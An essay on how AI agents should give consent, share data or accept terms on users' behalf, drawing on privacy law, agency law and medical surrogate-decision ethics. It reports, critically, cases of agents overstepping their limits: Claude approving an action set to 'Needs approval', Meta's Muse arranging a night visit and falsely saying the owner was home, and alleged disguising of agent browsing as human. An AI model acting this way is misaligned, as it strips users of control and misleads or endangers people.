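# Standards for AI agents that give consent on behalf of their users

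## What it means for an AI agent to consent for a user

An AI agent consents for a user when it accepts terms, grants a permission or releases personal data in that user's name. The user, whose data is at stake, is the principal, meaning the person for whom the agent decides. People have long consented on behalf of others, as when lawyers sign for clients or relatives choose treatment for unconscious patients. In both cases, law and professional ethics set out how the choice should be made and who is responsible for it. Designers of AI agents have no settled standard of this kind.

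### What consent does

Consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient, and a lender who reads a stranger's bank records without it invades that person's privacy. *From Hippocrates to AI* (2025), an essay on the community site of the AI company Hugging Face, compares consent to a gate that one person opens to let another through. Some writers call this power to permit "moral magic". Ajmani, Stapleton and colleagues use the phrase as a warning in *Data Agency Theory* (2024), because in technology a single agreement can give a company unfettered access to large amounts of data.

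An act with such effects needs conditions, and medicine supplied the first of them. The Hippocratic tradition advised physicians to hide most things from their patients. After the medical atrocities of the Second World War the Nuremberg Code set new standards, and modern medical ethics, as Hugging Face summarises it, asks that the person consenting have capacity and information and act voluntarily. Data protection law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adds that consent must be specific and must come through a clear affirmative act. That makes five conditions:

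- Capacity: the person is able to understand the choice and make it.
- Information: the person knows who wants the data, which data, and what will happen to it.
- Freedom: nobody coerces or manipulates the person, and refusing is a real option.
- Specificity: the consent covers a stated use and does not stretch to others.
- An affirmative act: the person does something to signal agreement. Silence does not count.

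Everyday online consent often falls short of this list. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a study of web tracking, cites research on sites that install tracking cookies before the visitor has answered, and on banners that nudge visitors towards "accept" or treat doing nothing as a yes. Terms of service also fall short on freedom, because users cannot negotiate them, as Ajmani and colleagues point out, and must accept the whole document or stay away. Ajmani and colleagues also describe the case of Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that runs a suicide hotline by text message. Politico reported in 2022 that the organisation had used its crisis conversations to train a customer service chatbot. Crisis Text Line replied that users had agreed to lengthy terms, which allowed business uses of the data. It is hard to believe that many of those users knew this when they agreed.

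Using an agent changes which conditions for valid consent are hard to meet. It can read a forty-page policy in seconds, and a countdown timer does not pressure it. But the user may know nothing about the particular release it agreed to. Whether the law accepts such consent depends on the kind of decision and the jurisdiction.

### The consent decisions an agent meets

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with other software so that it can use external tools. The model runs in a loop, so the agent can keep acting when the user is not watching. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such agents as account-level proxies that, once authorised by the user, can read information, fill in forms, draft messages and carry out multi-step tasks inside the user's accounts. An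 agent's right to act there comes only from the account holder's permission.

In the course of ordinary errands, an agent of this kind meets at least five sorts of request:

- cookie choices on the websites it visits;
- app permissions, such as access to a calendar, a folder or a location;
- terms of service, when it opens an account or uses a new service;
- requests to release stored data, such as an address or a passport number, to a tool or to another agent;
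- requests to authorise a bank to share the user's records with a third party.

The cookie banner looks the most trivial of these, but agents have handled it inconsistently. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on three banner designs, with ten trials per model for each design. When the banner was a footer that a visitor could ignore, Claude and Gemini accepted its cookies in all ten trials and GPT-4o never did. When the banner blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted in eight trials and the other two in all ten. All three models balked at a crudely manipulative banner, and none opened the detailed settings. These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest. Still, a user's choice of model would have determined whether a site with the footer banner could track them.

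Releasing stored data raises a different difficulty, because an agent may do it several times during one errand. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They observe that existing consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event in which one person agrees to one service's request for one stated purpose. In their hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives the user's address to the first restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to a second, which the user might have preferred anyway. The first restaurant keeps the address, although the user gave only one instruction and never considered that disclosure.

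Access to financial data is even broader. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Fortune that an agent with access to a credit card immediately takes in the whole transaction history. He warned that there is "no taking back" what the agent has already accessed (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

### Why users hand the decisions over

People receive so many consent requests that they start answering without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German firm Bitkom Research, cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 76% said that cookie banners annoyed them. Close to half gave a blanket answer, with 24% accepting everything and 21% rejecting everything, while a third customised their choices. Among the 500 most popular German websites, researchers found that 86% of those with a "reject"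 option used visual nudging to encourage acceptance. *Nobody should control the end user* (2025), a study of Indian internet users, reviews earlier work which found that people ignored long, complex notices or accepted them unread, and that fatigue led to automatic acceptance.

Agents at first added to the load, since a cautious agent asks its user before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most data on how users respond. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one prompt with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from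 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

These figures warrant caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the prompts concerned computer commands rather than personal data. Low stakes might well explain the poor catch rate, but they explain the decline less well, since the stakes were as low at the first prompt as at the fiftieth. The same users also reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for their approval, so they can say no when the question seems worth reading.

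*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they watched an agent based on the task's risk and their trust in the agent, but also on time and fatigue. An approval clicked late in a long session is therefore weak evidence of what the person wants, and an agent that learns from such clicks will treat some effects of fatigue as the user's wishes.

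Researchers have begun to propose that agents make some consent decisions themselves, rather than only relay the user's. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) starts from the premise that much of an agent's value comes from automation. It uses a survey of 205 people, who responded to hypothetical scenarios, to design a model that predicts their permission decisions. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes an agent that makes routine consent choices based on a profile of the user and returns unclear or high-risk ones to the user.

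### Messenger, delegate and surrogate

An AI agent can handle a request for a user's consent as a messenger, a delegate or a surrogate. A messenger passes on a choice the user has made. A delegate applies a rule the user set earlier, such as "reject all optional cookies". A surrogate decides when the user has given no instruction. The term "surrogate" comes from medicine, where it means a person who makes decisions for a patient who cannot, whereas an agent's user usually can decide but is absent, busy or tired of being asked.

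One product can move between these roles. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode acted as a messenger, asking for explicit approval of every action that fell under a permission policy. Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". The first two settings make it a delegate, and the third appears to make it a messenger. Yet with "Needs approval" selected, Claude once approved the creation of an email draft on its own. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The action was minor, but Claude had acted as a surrogate instead of a messenger, and nothing on the screen indicated this to the user.

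A case in Toronto in September 2026 had larger consequences. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, asked Muse, Meta's new AI agent, to handle enquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb gave Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. Muse accepted an offer, sent the buyer the address and arranged a visit. The buyer came late at night while Robb was out, and Sataua reports that Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that Robb was there.

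Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls", and the company saw Muse as a delegate working within its permission. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Robb's position is stronger, because permission to answer messages covers how replies are sent but leaves open whether a stranger should come to the door that night. Muse decided that on its own. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user actually asked for, which did not happen here.

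Anyone can check whether a messenger passed on the choice correctly, or whether a delegate followed the rule. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, already applies similar tests. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) notes that it imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience, and that a delegate who goes beyond the authorised scope commits a wrong. A surrogate has no choice to pass on and no rule to follow, so it needs another standard, such as a prediction of what the user would choose, a judgement of the user's interests (medicine has versions of both) or a duty of loyalty. If the designer does not choose a standard, the product's default settings become one, and they may suit the company better than the user.

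If a designer never lets the agent act as a surrogate, the agent has to ask about everything the rules leave open. Jenkins and colleagues expect that to fail as cookie banners did, by teaching people to click through. Writing more rules helps up to a point, but some requests will always fall outside them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites Michael and Roesner's finding that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

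### An invented example: Meera's loan

Meera is an invented user whose agent is arranging a loan. The lender asks for twelve months of bank records, refreshed monthly for a year. A single copy of six months of records would be enough. Meera has said nothing about this kind of request.

By the end of that year, the lender would have seen about two years of transactions, four times what it needed. It would have seen half of them come in month by month after it made the loan.

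If the agent showed Meera the request and sent back her answer, it would be a messenger. If she had told it never to share more than six months of records, it could apply that rule as a delegate. She has given no such instruction, so if the agent decides alone, it acts as a surrogate. It can agree, refuse, or offer the lender the single six-month copy. It can also interrupt Meera and ask her.

The agent can err by releasing records that Meera would have withheld (a wrongful share) or by withholding records that she would have released (a wrongful refusal). If it wrongly refuses, she may lose the loan. The agent cannot tell from the request which error she would mind more. A borrower who needs the money by Friday may not care about the extra months, but one who expects to leave a job in the spring may care a good deal about the monthly refresh, because the lender would see which month the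 salary stopped.

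## Deciding which consents can be delegated

Designers need to decide whether an agent may give a particular consent at all before they decide how it should choose. Agency law can accommodate an agent's click on "I agree" fairly easily, but data protection law is much harder to satisfy through an intermediary. So the same click can commit a user to a contract and still leave the tracking that comes with it unlawful.

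### When an agent's click binds the user

In law, an agent is a person. Under the American definition, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes, the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. Software cannot agree to anything, so an AI agent does not meet this definition. Lawyers can deal with this in two ways. They can treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it does is the user's own act, or they can apply the rules for human representatives, so that the user is responsible only for what the agent had authority to do.

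The choice matters when the agent makes a mistake. American law leans towards treating the agent as a tool. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which terms agents have accepted, takes this to mean that such contracts bind users without their knowledge. The section is slightly weaker than that, since it only keeps ignorance from preventing a contract and leaves the rest to ordinary contract law.

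Camillia Rida, a trainee lawyer in Paris, describes the European position in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (2025). The agent has no legal personality and is only a means of expressing the user's will, yet its click binds the user only within the authority the user granted. Article 1156 of the French Civil Code has the same rule for human representatives, with an exception called apparent authority. An act beyond the representative's powers still binds the principal if the other side legitimately believed the representative had those powers, for instance because of how the principal behaved. For consent, the rules on representatives seem a better model than treating the agent as a mere tool, because an agent can improvise, as Meta's did in the Toronto case.

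Actual authority can be express or implied. If Meera tells her agent to get her a loan, the agent has express authority to apply and implied authority to do what an application ordinarily requires, which plausibly includes sending six months of bank records. Its implied authority probably does not cover a year of monthly refreshes of those records, because the lender does not need them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that apparent authority requires the principal, here the user, to have represented by words or conduct that the agent had authority, and the other party to have reasonably relied on that. The agent's own assurance is not enough, but its use of the user's login is strong evidence of authority. The buyer in Toronto received messages from Matt Robb's own Marketplace account, and so had good reason to think Robb had agreed to the visit. Robb might have a claim against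 Meta, but he would find it hard to tell the buyer that there had never been an appointment.

Agents that pass for their users make this problem worse. In November 2025, as Rida recounts, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its Comet agent had improperly entered customer accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes the claims. If a website's operator cannot tell an agent from its user, the operator has no reason to ask what the agent is allowed to do, and relying on the click looks reasonable. Europe's digital identity wallets may eventually let operators check an agent's limits.

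The ordinary grounds for escaping a contract also still apply. Rida lists mistake, fraud and duress, and expects courts to apply them to new facts, such as a faulty recommendation, an interface that pressures users to click, or a service that people can reach only through one assistant. The standard is still the human consumer, so a court should not expect more sophistication from someone merely because software helped them.

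### Why the same click can fail under data protection law

Most of the conditions for valid consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are in Article 4(11), which requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject is the person whom the data concern. The GDPR does not forbid consent through a representative, but it expressly provides for it only in Article 8, which allows a parent to give or authorise consent for a child who uses online services.

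Article 7 of the GDPR requires the company to be able to demonstrate that the person consented, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The GDPR has no equivalent of apparent authority. If a shop reasonably but wrongly believes that a customer has agreed to tracking, it does not have consent to track them, even if the sale itself is binding.

The data protection blogger ava argues in *can agentic AI consent on your behalf?* (2026) that a user who tells an agent to buy the cheapest rosemary lotion has agreed to the purchase but not to a pop-up that shares data with the shop's 1,337 partners. A standing instruction to accept everything does not solve this, in ava's view, because the user still knows nothing about the shop's policy or its list of partners.

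A personal blog has no legal authority, but the official texts support the same conclusion. Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, people can consent by choosing technical settings, so software can convey their consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that consent through browser settings should distinguish between purposes, and that the information given to the user should name the companies involved. Few people could specify those purposes and companies in advance for websites they have not yet visited. An agent could collect the missing details at each site, but someone would still have to present them to the user.

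Many of an agent's disclosures do not rest on consent, so the question of delegating consent does not arise. Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR allows a company to process data that it needs to perform a contract with the person. A shop that must deliver lotion may use the customer's address on that basis, and the agent needs only the authority to place the order.

Sensitive data are at the other extreme. A company that relies on consent to process health, biometric, ethnic, political or other data covered by Article 9 needs explicit consent, which the EDPB's guidelines describe as an express statement by the person. An agent that passes on the user's own "yes" could meet this requirement, but it is hard to see how an agent that infers what the user would probably say could.

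### What regulators have said

Data protection authorities have begun to publish on AI agents, though mostly for the companies that deploy them. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the first, with a January 2026 report that is not formal guidance, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. One risk the ICO lists is that organisations will define the purposes of processing too broadly, so that a general-purpose agent can do any task. *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, highlights the ICO's warning that explicit consent to the use of sensitive data may be difficult to obtain with agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as using the system without that data.

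The ICO's most interesting idea for users, in its chapter on *Innovation opportunities*, is a hypothetical agent that holds a person's information on their own device. It compares several contract offers and picks one without giving the bidders any personal data. Where this works, no consent to disclosure is needed, so the agent never has to decide whether the user would have agreed to it.

Spain's authority, the AEPD, followed in February 2026 with a 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It is for organisations that process personal data with agents and expressly excludes agents in the domestic sphere. JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* notes that the guide stresses proper consent management. That helps a bank that runs a customer service agent, but gives little direct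 help to a customer whose own assistant is about to click "accept".

A proposal about browsers is the closest the EU has come to a general rule on automated consent. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Its Article 88b would have required websites to honour machine-readable signals of a person's privacy choices, and large browser makers would have had four years to offer such signals (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). In a February 2026 statement on the *Digital Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue, including through automated signals, as did the European Data Protection Supervisor that month.

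The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then dropped the article in a June 2026 paper after lobbying in which Google played a central part, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026). Nineteen organisations asked for its return, as Rijo reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (2026), and they wanted signals that would bind each company for each purpose. Such signals would come closer to meeting the GDPR's requirement of specific consent, but they would also make the setting much more complicated than a single switch.

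The Council kept the article out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. None of this is law yet. Rijo notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, and Cornelißen reports that Parliament expects to settle one in February 2027. The Council's text would still help agents that refuse consent, because websites would have to offer refusal in one click and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months.

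### Why refusing is easier to delegate than agreeing

California has gone further than the EU in letting others act for consumers, but mainly to restrict how businesses use their data. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act and its regulations, a consumer can appoint an "authorized agent", who must be a person or a business. An AI agent therefore cannot be one, though the company that runs it might qualify. With the consumer's signed permission, the authorized agent can tell a business to stop selling or sharing the consumer's data. It can also request a copy of the data, or have the data corrected or deleted. For these requests, the business may also require proof of the permission and either an identity check on the consumer or the consumer's direct confirmation.

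Software can also opt out on a user's behalf. California already treats a browser signal called Global Privacy Control as binding, as Khoshbakht notes on the blog of the analytics company Statnive. A 2025 state law requires browser makers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

Agreeing is harder to delegate than opting out. The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of consent lists the consumer, a legal guardian, someone with power of attorney, and a conservator, whom a court appoints to manage a person's affairs, as the people who may give it. An authorized agent with only a signed permission is not on the list. A consumer who wants to opt back in to data sales must request it and then separately confirm the request. Similarly, Article 21(5) of the GDPR lets people use automated means to object to the use of their data, but no article makes the same provision for consent. India's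 consent managers are an exception, since people can use them both to give and to withdraw consent.

Under the European rules on cookies, a refusal changes nothing, since a company without consent may not use the data anyway. That is one explanation for the tilt, but it fails for California, where a business may sell most adults' data until they object, so an opt-out changes a good deal.

A better explanation is that people can usually undo a mistaken refusal. A user who wanted personalised adverts can accept the cookies later, but nobody can recall data that have reached a broker. California's rules support this explanation, because they allow stricter checks on requests to delete data or obtain a copy than on requests to opt out. Deletion protects privacy at least as well as opting out does, but a mistaken deletion may be permanent. A request for a copy could give an impostor a consumer's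 whole file.

If this is right, a designer should ask whether the user could reverse the decision, and should not assume that "no" is always safe. Meera's agent could lose her the loan by refusing the lender's request. Withdrawing consent can also do harm, for instance by shutting down a medical monitoring service that someone depends on.

### Whether consent must be the person's own act

Even if the law accepted an agent's click, the click might lack the moral effect of consent. The argument against delegation is that consent has force because the holder of a right chooses to give it up, so if somebody else chooses, the right has simply lost its protection. Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) seems to support this. For Hurd, consent is a state of mind in which one person intends for another person to do something. An agent's click adds nothing to the user's state of mind, and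 a user who has never heard of a data broker can hardly intend for it to have her location.

Defenders of delegated consent reply that authorising a proxy is itself the person's own act. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan* (1651). He called the one who speaks or acts the "actor", and the one who owns those words and actions the "author". An agreement that the actor makes with authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defends the underlying idea that people can give up decisions without giving up their autonomy. Someone who chooses monastic discipline, for example, is not less autonomous for that reason alone.

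Hurd's theory can accommodate this reply. A traveller can intend for whichever airline her agent books to have her passport number, even if she doesn't know which airline that will be. Other philosophers, such as Tom Dougherty in *Yes Means Yes* (2015), hold that consent requires communication. Their view should also be able to accommodate proxies, since people often communicate through messengers.

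The reply applies only to consents that the user authorised the agent to give. Hobbes accepted this limit, writing that nobody is bound by an agreement made "against, or beside the authority he gave". So the dispute is about how specific the authority must be. An instruction such as "accept whatever you have to" hardly expresses a view about any particular disclosure, and a user who gives it may be horrified by what the agent accepts.

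Older institutions have usually required more specific authority for acts with higher stakes. Under Article 1155 of the French Civil Code, a power granted in general terms covers only acts that preserve or administer the principal's affairs. The Catholic Church allows marriage by proxy, but canon 1105 requires a special mandate to marry a specific person. If the absent party revokes the mandate before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid even if the proxy does not know. Some acts cannot be done by proxy. In California, a power of attorney cannot authorise anyone to make the principal's will. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. J.A.* (2011) that nobody can consent in advance to sexual acts that will take place while they are unconscious, because the law requires conscious consent throughout.

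Medical research is a closer parallel because people who donate tissue to a biobank cannot know which studies will use it. Christine Grady and colleagues, in *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* (2015), distinguish blanket consent, which has no limits, from broad consent, which permits a range of future studies under some restrictions. They defend broad consent when there is oversight of later studies and, where feasible, continuing contact with donors. Usually no ethics committee oversees a consumer agent, and the company that sold it may profit from the disclosures it approves, which is a reason to interpret a user's broad authority more narrowly than a donor's.

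A reasonable test for an agent is whether the user, on seeing the disclosure afterwards, would recognise it as something they had authorised. The user's instruction should specify whatever would be likely to change their mind, normally the kind of recipient, the data, the purpose and the duration, but it need not name every recipient. The test is imperfect because people cannot list in advance everything that would matter to them. Meera might approve monthly updates in January and regret it once she decides to leave her job. The test is also looser than the EDPB's guidelines, so an authorisation that is morally adequate could still fail legally in Europe.

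### A working sort

Reversibility, sensitivity and the need for specific authority suggest three classes of consent.

| Class | What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freely delegable | General permission to carry out the errand | Rejecting a website's optional cookies |
| Delegable only on a specific instruction | An instruction that fixes the kind of recipient, the data, the purpose and the duration | Giving a passport number to the airline that the user is booking |
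| Reserved to the user | The user's own answer to this request | Letting a DNA-testing company pass genetic data to a drug developer |

Most decisions that can be freely delegated are either refusals the user can reverse or small disclosures the errand requires. Giving a shop the delivery address for an order qualifies, but giving a restaurant an address before checking that it has a table does not, because the agent could check first.

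Some consents require a specific instruction from the user, which can be a rule such as "give my passport number to any airline you book for me, for that booking only". These include accepting terms of service for a new account, accepting tracking cookies, and agreeing to delete old photographs, since that loss may be permanent. In Europe, though, a cookie instruction detailed enough to satisfy the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would come close to asking the user at every site.

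When a consent is reserved for the user, the agent can still explain the request, point out an unusual clause and pass on the user's answer, but it cannot answer for the user. Only a few consents must be reserved this way, or users will soon answer by reflex. *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents*, from Consumer Reports, describes a workshop where participants, including experts from Google, OpenAI and Visa, worried about "permission fatigue".

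Meera's request belongs in the middle class. Under agency law, the agent might have implied authority to send six months of records, but bank records are revealing and she cannot get them back, so the agent should have her instruction first. Suppose she says, "Send this lender whatever bank records it needs for the loan." That settles the recipient, the kind of data and the purpose, but not whether the agent should accept the twelve months and the monthly refresh if the lender insists on them, or offer only a single six-month copy and risk losing the loan.

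## Choosing between instructions, predicted wishes and best interests

Meera's instruction does not cover a lender that insists on more records than it needs. If the agent is to decide how to respond without her, it needs a standard. Medicine has three standards for deciding on a patient's behalf, and doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued over them for half a century.

### The usual order

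Two American philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, gave the standards their classic treatment in *Deciding for Others* (1990). Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the order that medical ethics now widely accepts:

1. Known instructions: the surrogate follows the treatment wishes that the patient expressed earlier, ideally in a written advance directive.
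2. Substituted judgment: without such instructions, the surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made, going by the patient's values, past choices and remarks on related subjects.
3. Best interests: if the patient was never competent, or nobody knows what the patient valued, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most, judging by what a reasonable person would want.

The order reflects the priority that modern medical ethics gives to autonomy over welfare. Instructions come first partly because they are better evidence, since the patient formed the wish and stated it. Buchanan and Brock gave a further reason, that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Giving an instruction is an act of will, like signing a contract, and its authority doesn't depend on what anyone predicts the patient would want.

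The distinction matters for agents, which will usually have far more evidence of how their users behave than instructions from them. Suppose Meera has told her agent never to share more than six months of records, but a very accurate model of her behaviour predicts that she would click "yes" to twelve. The agent should still stop at six, because she never meant her past clicks as instructions.

Broström (2007) notes in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, that some writers put substituted judgment first. They treat a directive as only the best available evidence of what the patient would decide, and as obsolete once it no longer matches what the patient would decide now. The dispute is serious for a patient with dementia who signed a directive ten years ago, but much less so for an agent's user, because the agent can ask the user whether an old rule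 still stands.

### How the standards entered the law

*Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces substituted judgment to English property cases, starting with *Ex parte Whitbread* in 1815. Courts could spend an incapacitated person's property only for that person's benefit, so they could not help a needy relative even when the owner would clearly have wanted to. Judges avoided this restriction by considering what the owner would have done. Broström adds that the relatives themselves brought these claims, hoping for a share of the owner's surplus income. Some courts looked for evidence about the particular owner, while others considered what any reasonable person in the owner's position would do, which required hardly any evidence.

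American courts brought the predicted-wishes standard into medicine in the 1960s and 1970s. The best-known case is *In re Quinlan*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1976. Karen Quinlan, aged 22, was in a vegetative state, and her father wanted authority to have her respirator withdrawn. The court found her earlier conversations with friends too weak as evidence of her wishes, but still allowed her guardian and family to give their "best judgment" about whether she would choose to stop treatment. The court reasoned that society should accept their answer because the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way for themselves or those closest to them, which is an odd basis for a standard about one person's wishes.

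A Massachusetts case went further a year later. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had leukaemia, and had lived all his life with a profound intellectual disability. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (Justice Liacos, 1977), the court decided about chemotherapy by considering what he would choose if he were competent, though he never had been. As Broström says of similar nineteenth-century cases, there can be no meaningful evidence of what such a person would decide, beyond evidence of what reasonable people generally decide.

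Courts have also disagreed about how much evidence a surrogate needs. In *Matter of Conroy*, the guardian of an 84-year-old woman wanted her feeding tube removed. New Jersey's highest court allowed withdrawal when it is "clear that the particular patient would have refused the treatment" (quoted in New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, 1990). In *Matter of Jobes* (1987), the same court upheld a family's decision without clear and convincing evidence of the patient's own intention. The US Supreme Court then ruled in *Cruzan* (1990) that Missouri could demand such evidence. The designer of an agent must also decide how sure the agent must be of the user's wishes before it acts on them, though usually with much less at stake.

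### England's single test

English law considers a person's wishes as part of a best-interests test, with no separate step for substituted judgment. Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests. Section 4 requires the decider to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement, along with the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's own decision.

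The official explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe best interests as an objective test, not substituted judgment. No factor on the Act's list automatically outranks another, although the notes say that well-considered written statements can be expected to carry particular weight. Instructions keep their priority in one area, because a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment binds doctors. The UK Supreme Court later put more emphasis on the patient's perspective in *Aintree v James* (2013), where Lady Hale wrote that the test's purpose is to consider matters "from the patient's point of view", though the patient's wishes need not always prevail.

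The Act's definition of incapacity requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so it does not cover Meera, who is only busy. The closest figure in the Act to her agent is someone who holds a lasting power of attorney over another person's property. Such an attorney may act while the donor, who granted the power, still has capacity, but must act in the donor's best interests even then. English law therefore already covers a situation in which one person decides for another who could have decided alone, and it does not let the attorney rely on a guess about what the donor would have said.

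### Objections to substituted judgment

Substituted judgment has two parts, as Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp point out in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), and critics have attacked both. The surrogate first works out what the patient would have decided, then treats that answer as the right thing to do.

Three American physicians, Alexia Torke, Caleb Alexander and John Lantos, argue in *Substituted Judgment* (2008) that surrogates cannot reliably decide as the patient would. Relatives often predict wrongly, patients change their minds, and many patients would rather leave a decision to their family and doctors than have their own earlier preferences control it. The physicians conclude that the standard "amounts to complicated guesswork". They would have families talk about who the patient is as an individual instead of guessing what the patient would decide, and would set limits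 through a best interests test that draws on community norms.

Broström replies that a standard can be used to judge decisions or to make them, and that failing as a way to make decisions does not discredit it as a way to judge them. For example, what the surrogate would personally want is a poor standard for judging a decision, but it might be a useful rule of thumb for working out what the patient would want. In *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, Johansson and Broström (2014) examine three objections from empirical research and find that none is a reason to abandon the standard.

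This reply is correct and useful to designers. They can judge an agent by whether its releases match what users would choose, while giving it a much cruder rule to follow, such as "offer the minimum first". Broström's other reply is less convincing. The accuracy studies compare surrogates' predictions with patients' answers to imagined scenarios, but Broström thinks the predictions should be compared with what patients would decide if they were well informed and had thought the matter through. Nobody can observe that decision in an unconscious patient. Broström allows that better studies could provide some evidence about it, but the argument comes close to ruling out any evidence against the standard.

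Another problem, which Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) identify in *What the patient would have decided*, is that the standard does not specify how competent a patient the surrogate should imagine, or in what circumstances that patient decides. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* examines possible versions of this patient. The patient's last competent moment may have come after years of slow decline. The patient's characteristic state may have been mild depression, and a patient in that state would probably make no decision at all. An idealised patient, with perfect judgement and perfect conditions, never existed, so it is hard to see how obeying that patient respects the real one.

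*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* proposes a different question: "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" The surrogate uses their own reasoning but starts from the patient's values. In the paper's example, a retired philosopher values his family and the life of the mind, but anxiety has distorted his judgement in old age. After a severe stroke leaves him permanently unconscious, his daughter can reason from his values without copying his anxious judgement.

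That seems a sensible approach for a daughter, but it is riskier for an AI agent because the agent's way of reasoning comes from the company that trained it. Values rarely settle a decision completely, so the company's training would settle the rest.

The moral part of the standard has its own difficulty, because predicting a person's choice is different from the person making it. Broström lists the usual reasons for respecting people's decisions: deciding develops their abilities, they enjoy being in control, they know their own interests best, free choice may be valuable in itself, and they can answer for what they chose. Broström argues that, without further argument, none of these reasons shows why a surrogate should follow a choice the patient never made. Broström and Johansson (2007) raise the same doubt about consent in *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?*.

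Broström's own defence of substituted judgment is that it expresses respect. The surrogate recognises that the patient has a point of view by trying to see the situation as the patient would, and an honest mistake does the patient no wrong. This justification does not transfer well to software, because a user has little reason to value an agent's wrong guess as a mark of respect and would probably want the data back.

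Phillips and Wendler offer a more practical defence. They agree that nobody can respect an unconscious patient's freedom to choose, but argue that a surrogate can still promote the life the patient valued. On this "endorsed life" view, the patient's likely decision is only a rule of thumb. Their main example is a patient who always refused injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused on religious grounds, the surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. If she refused out of a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless, her past refusals are no reason to withhold the drugs.

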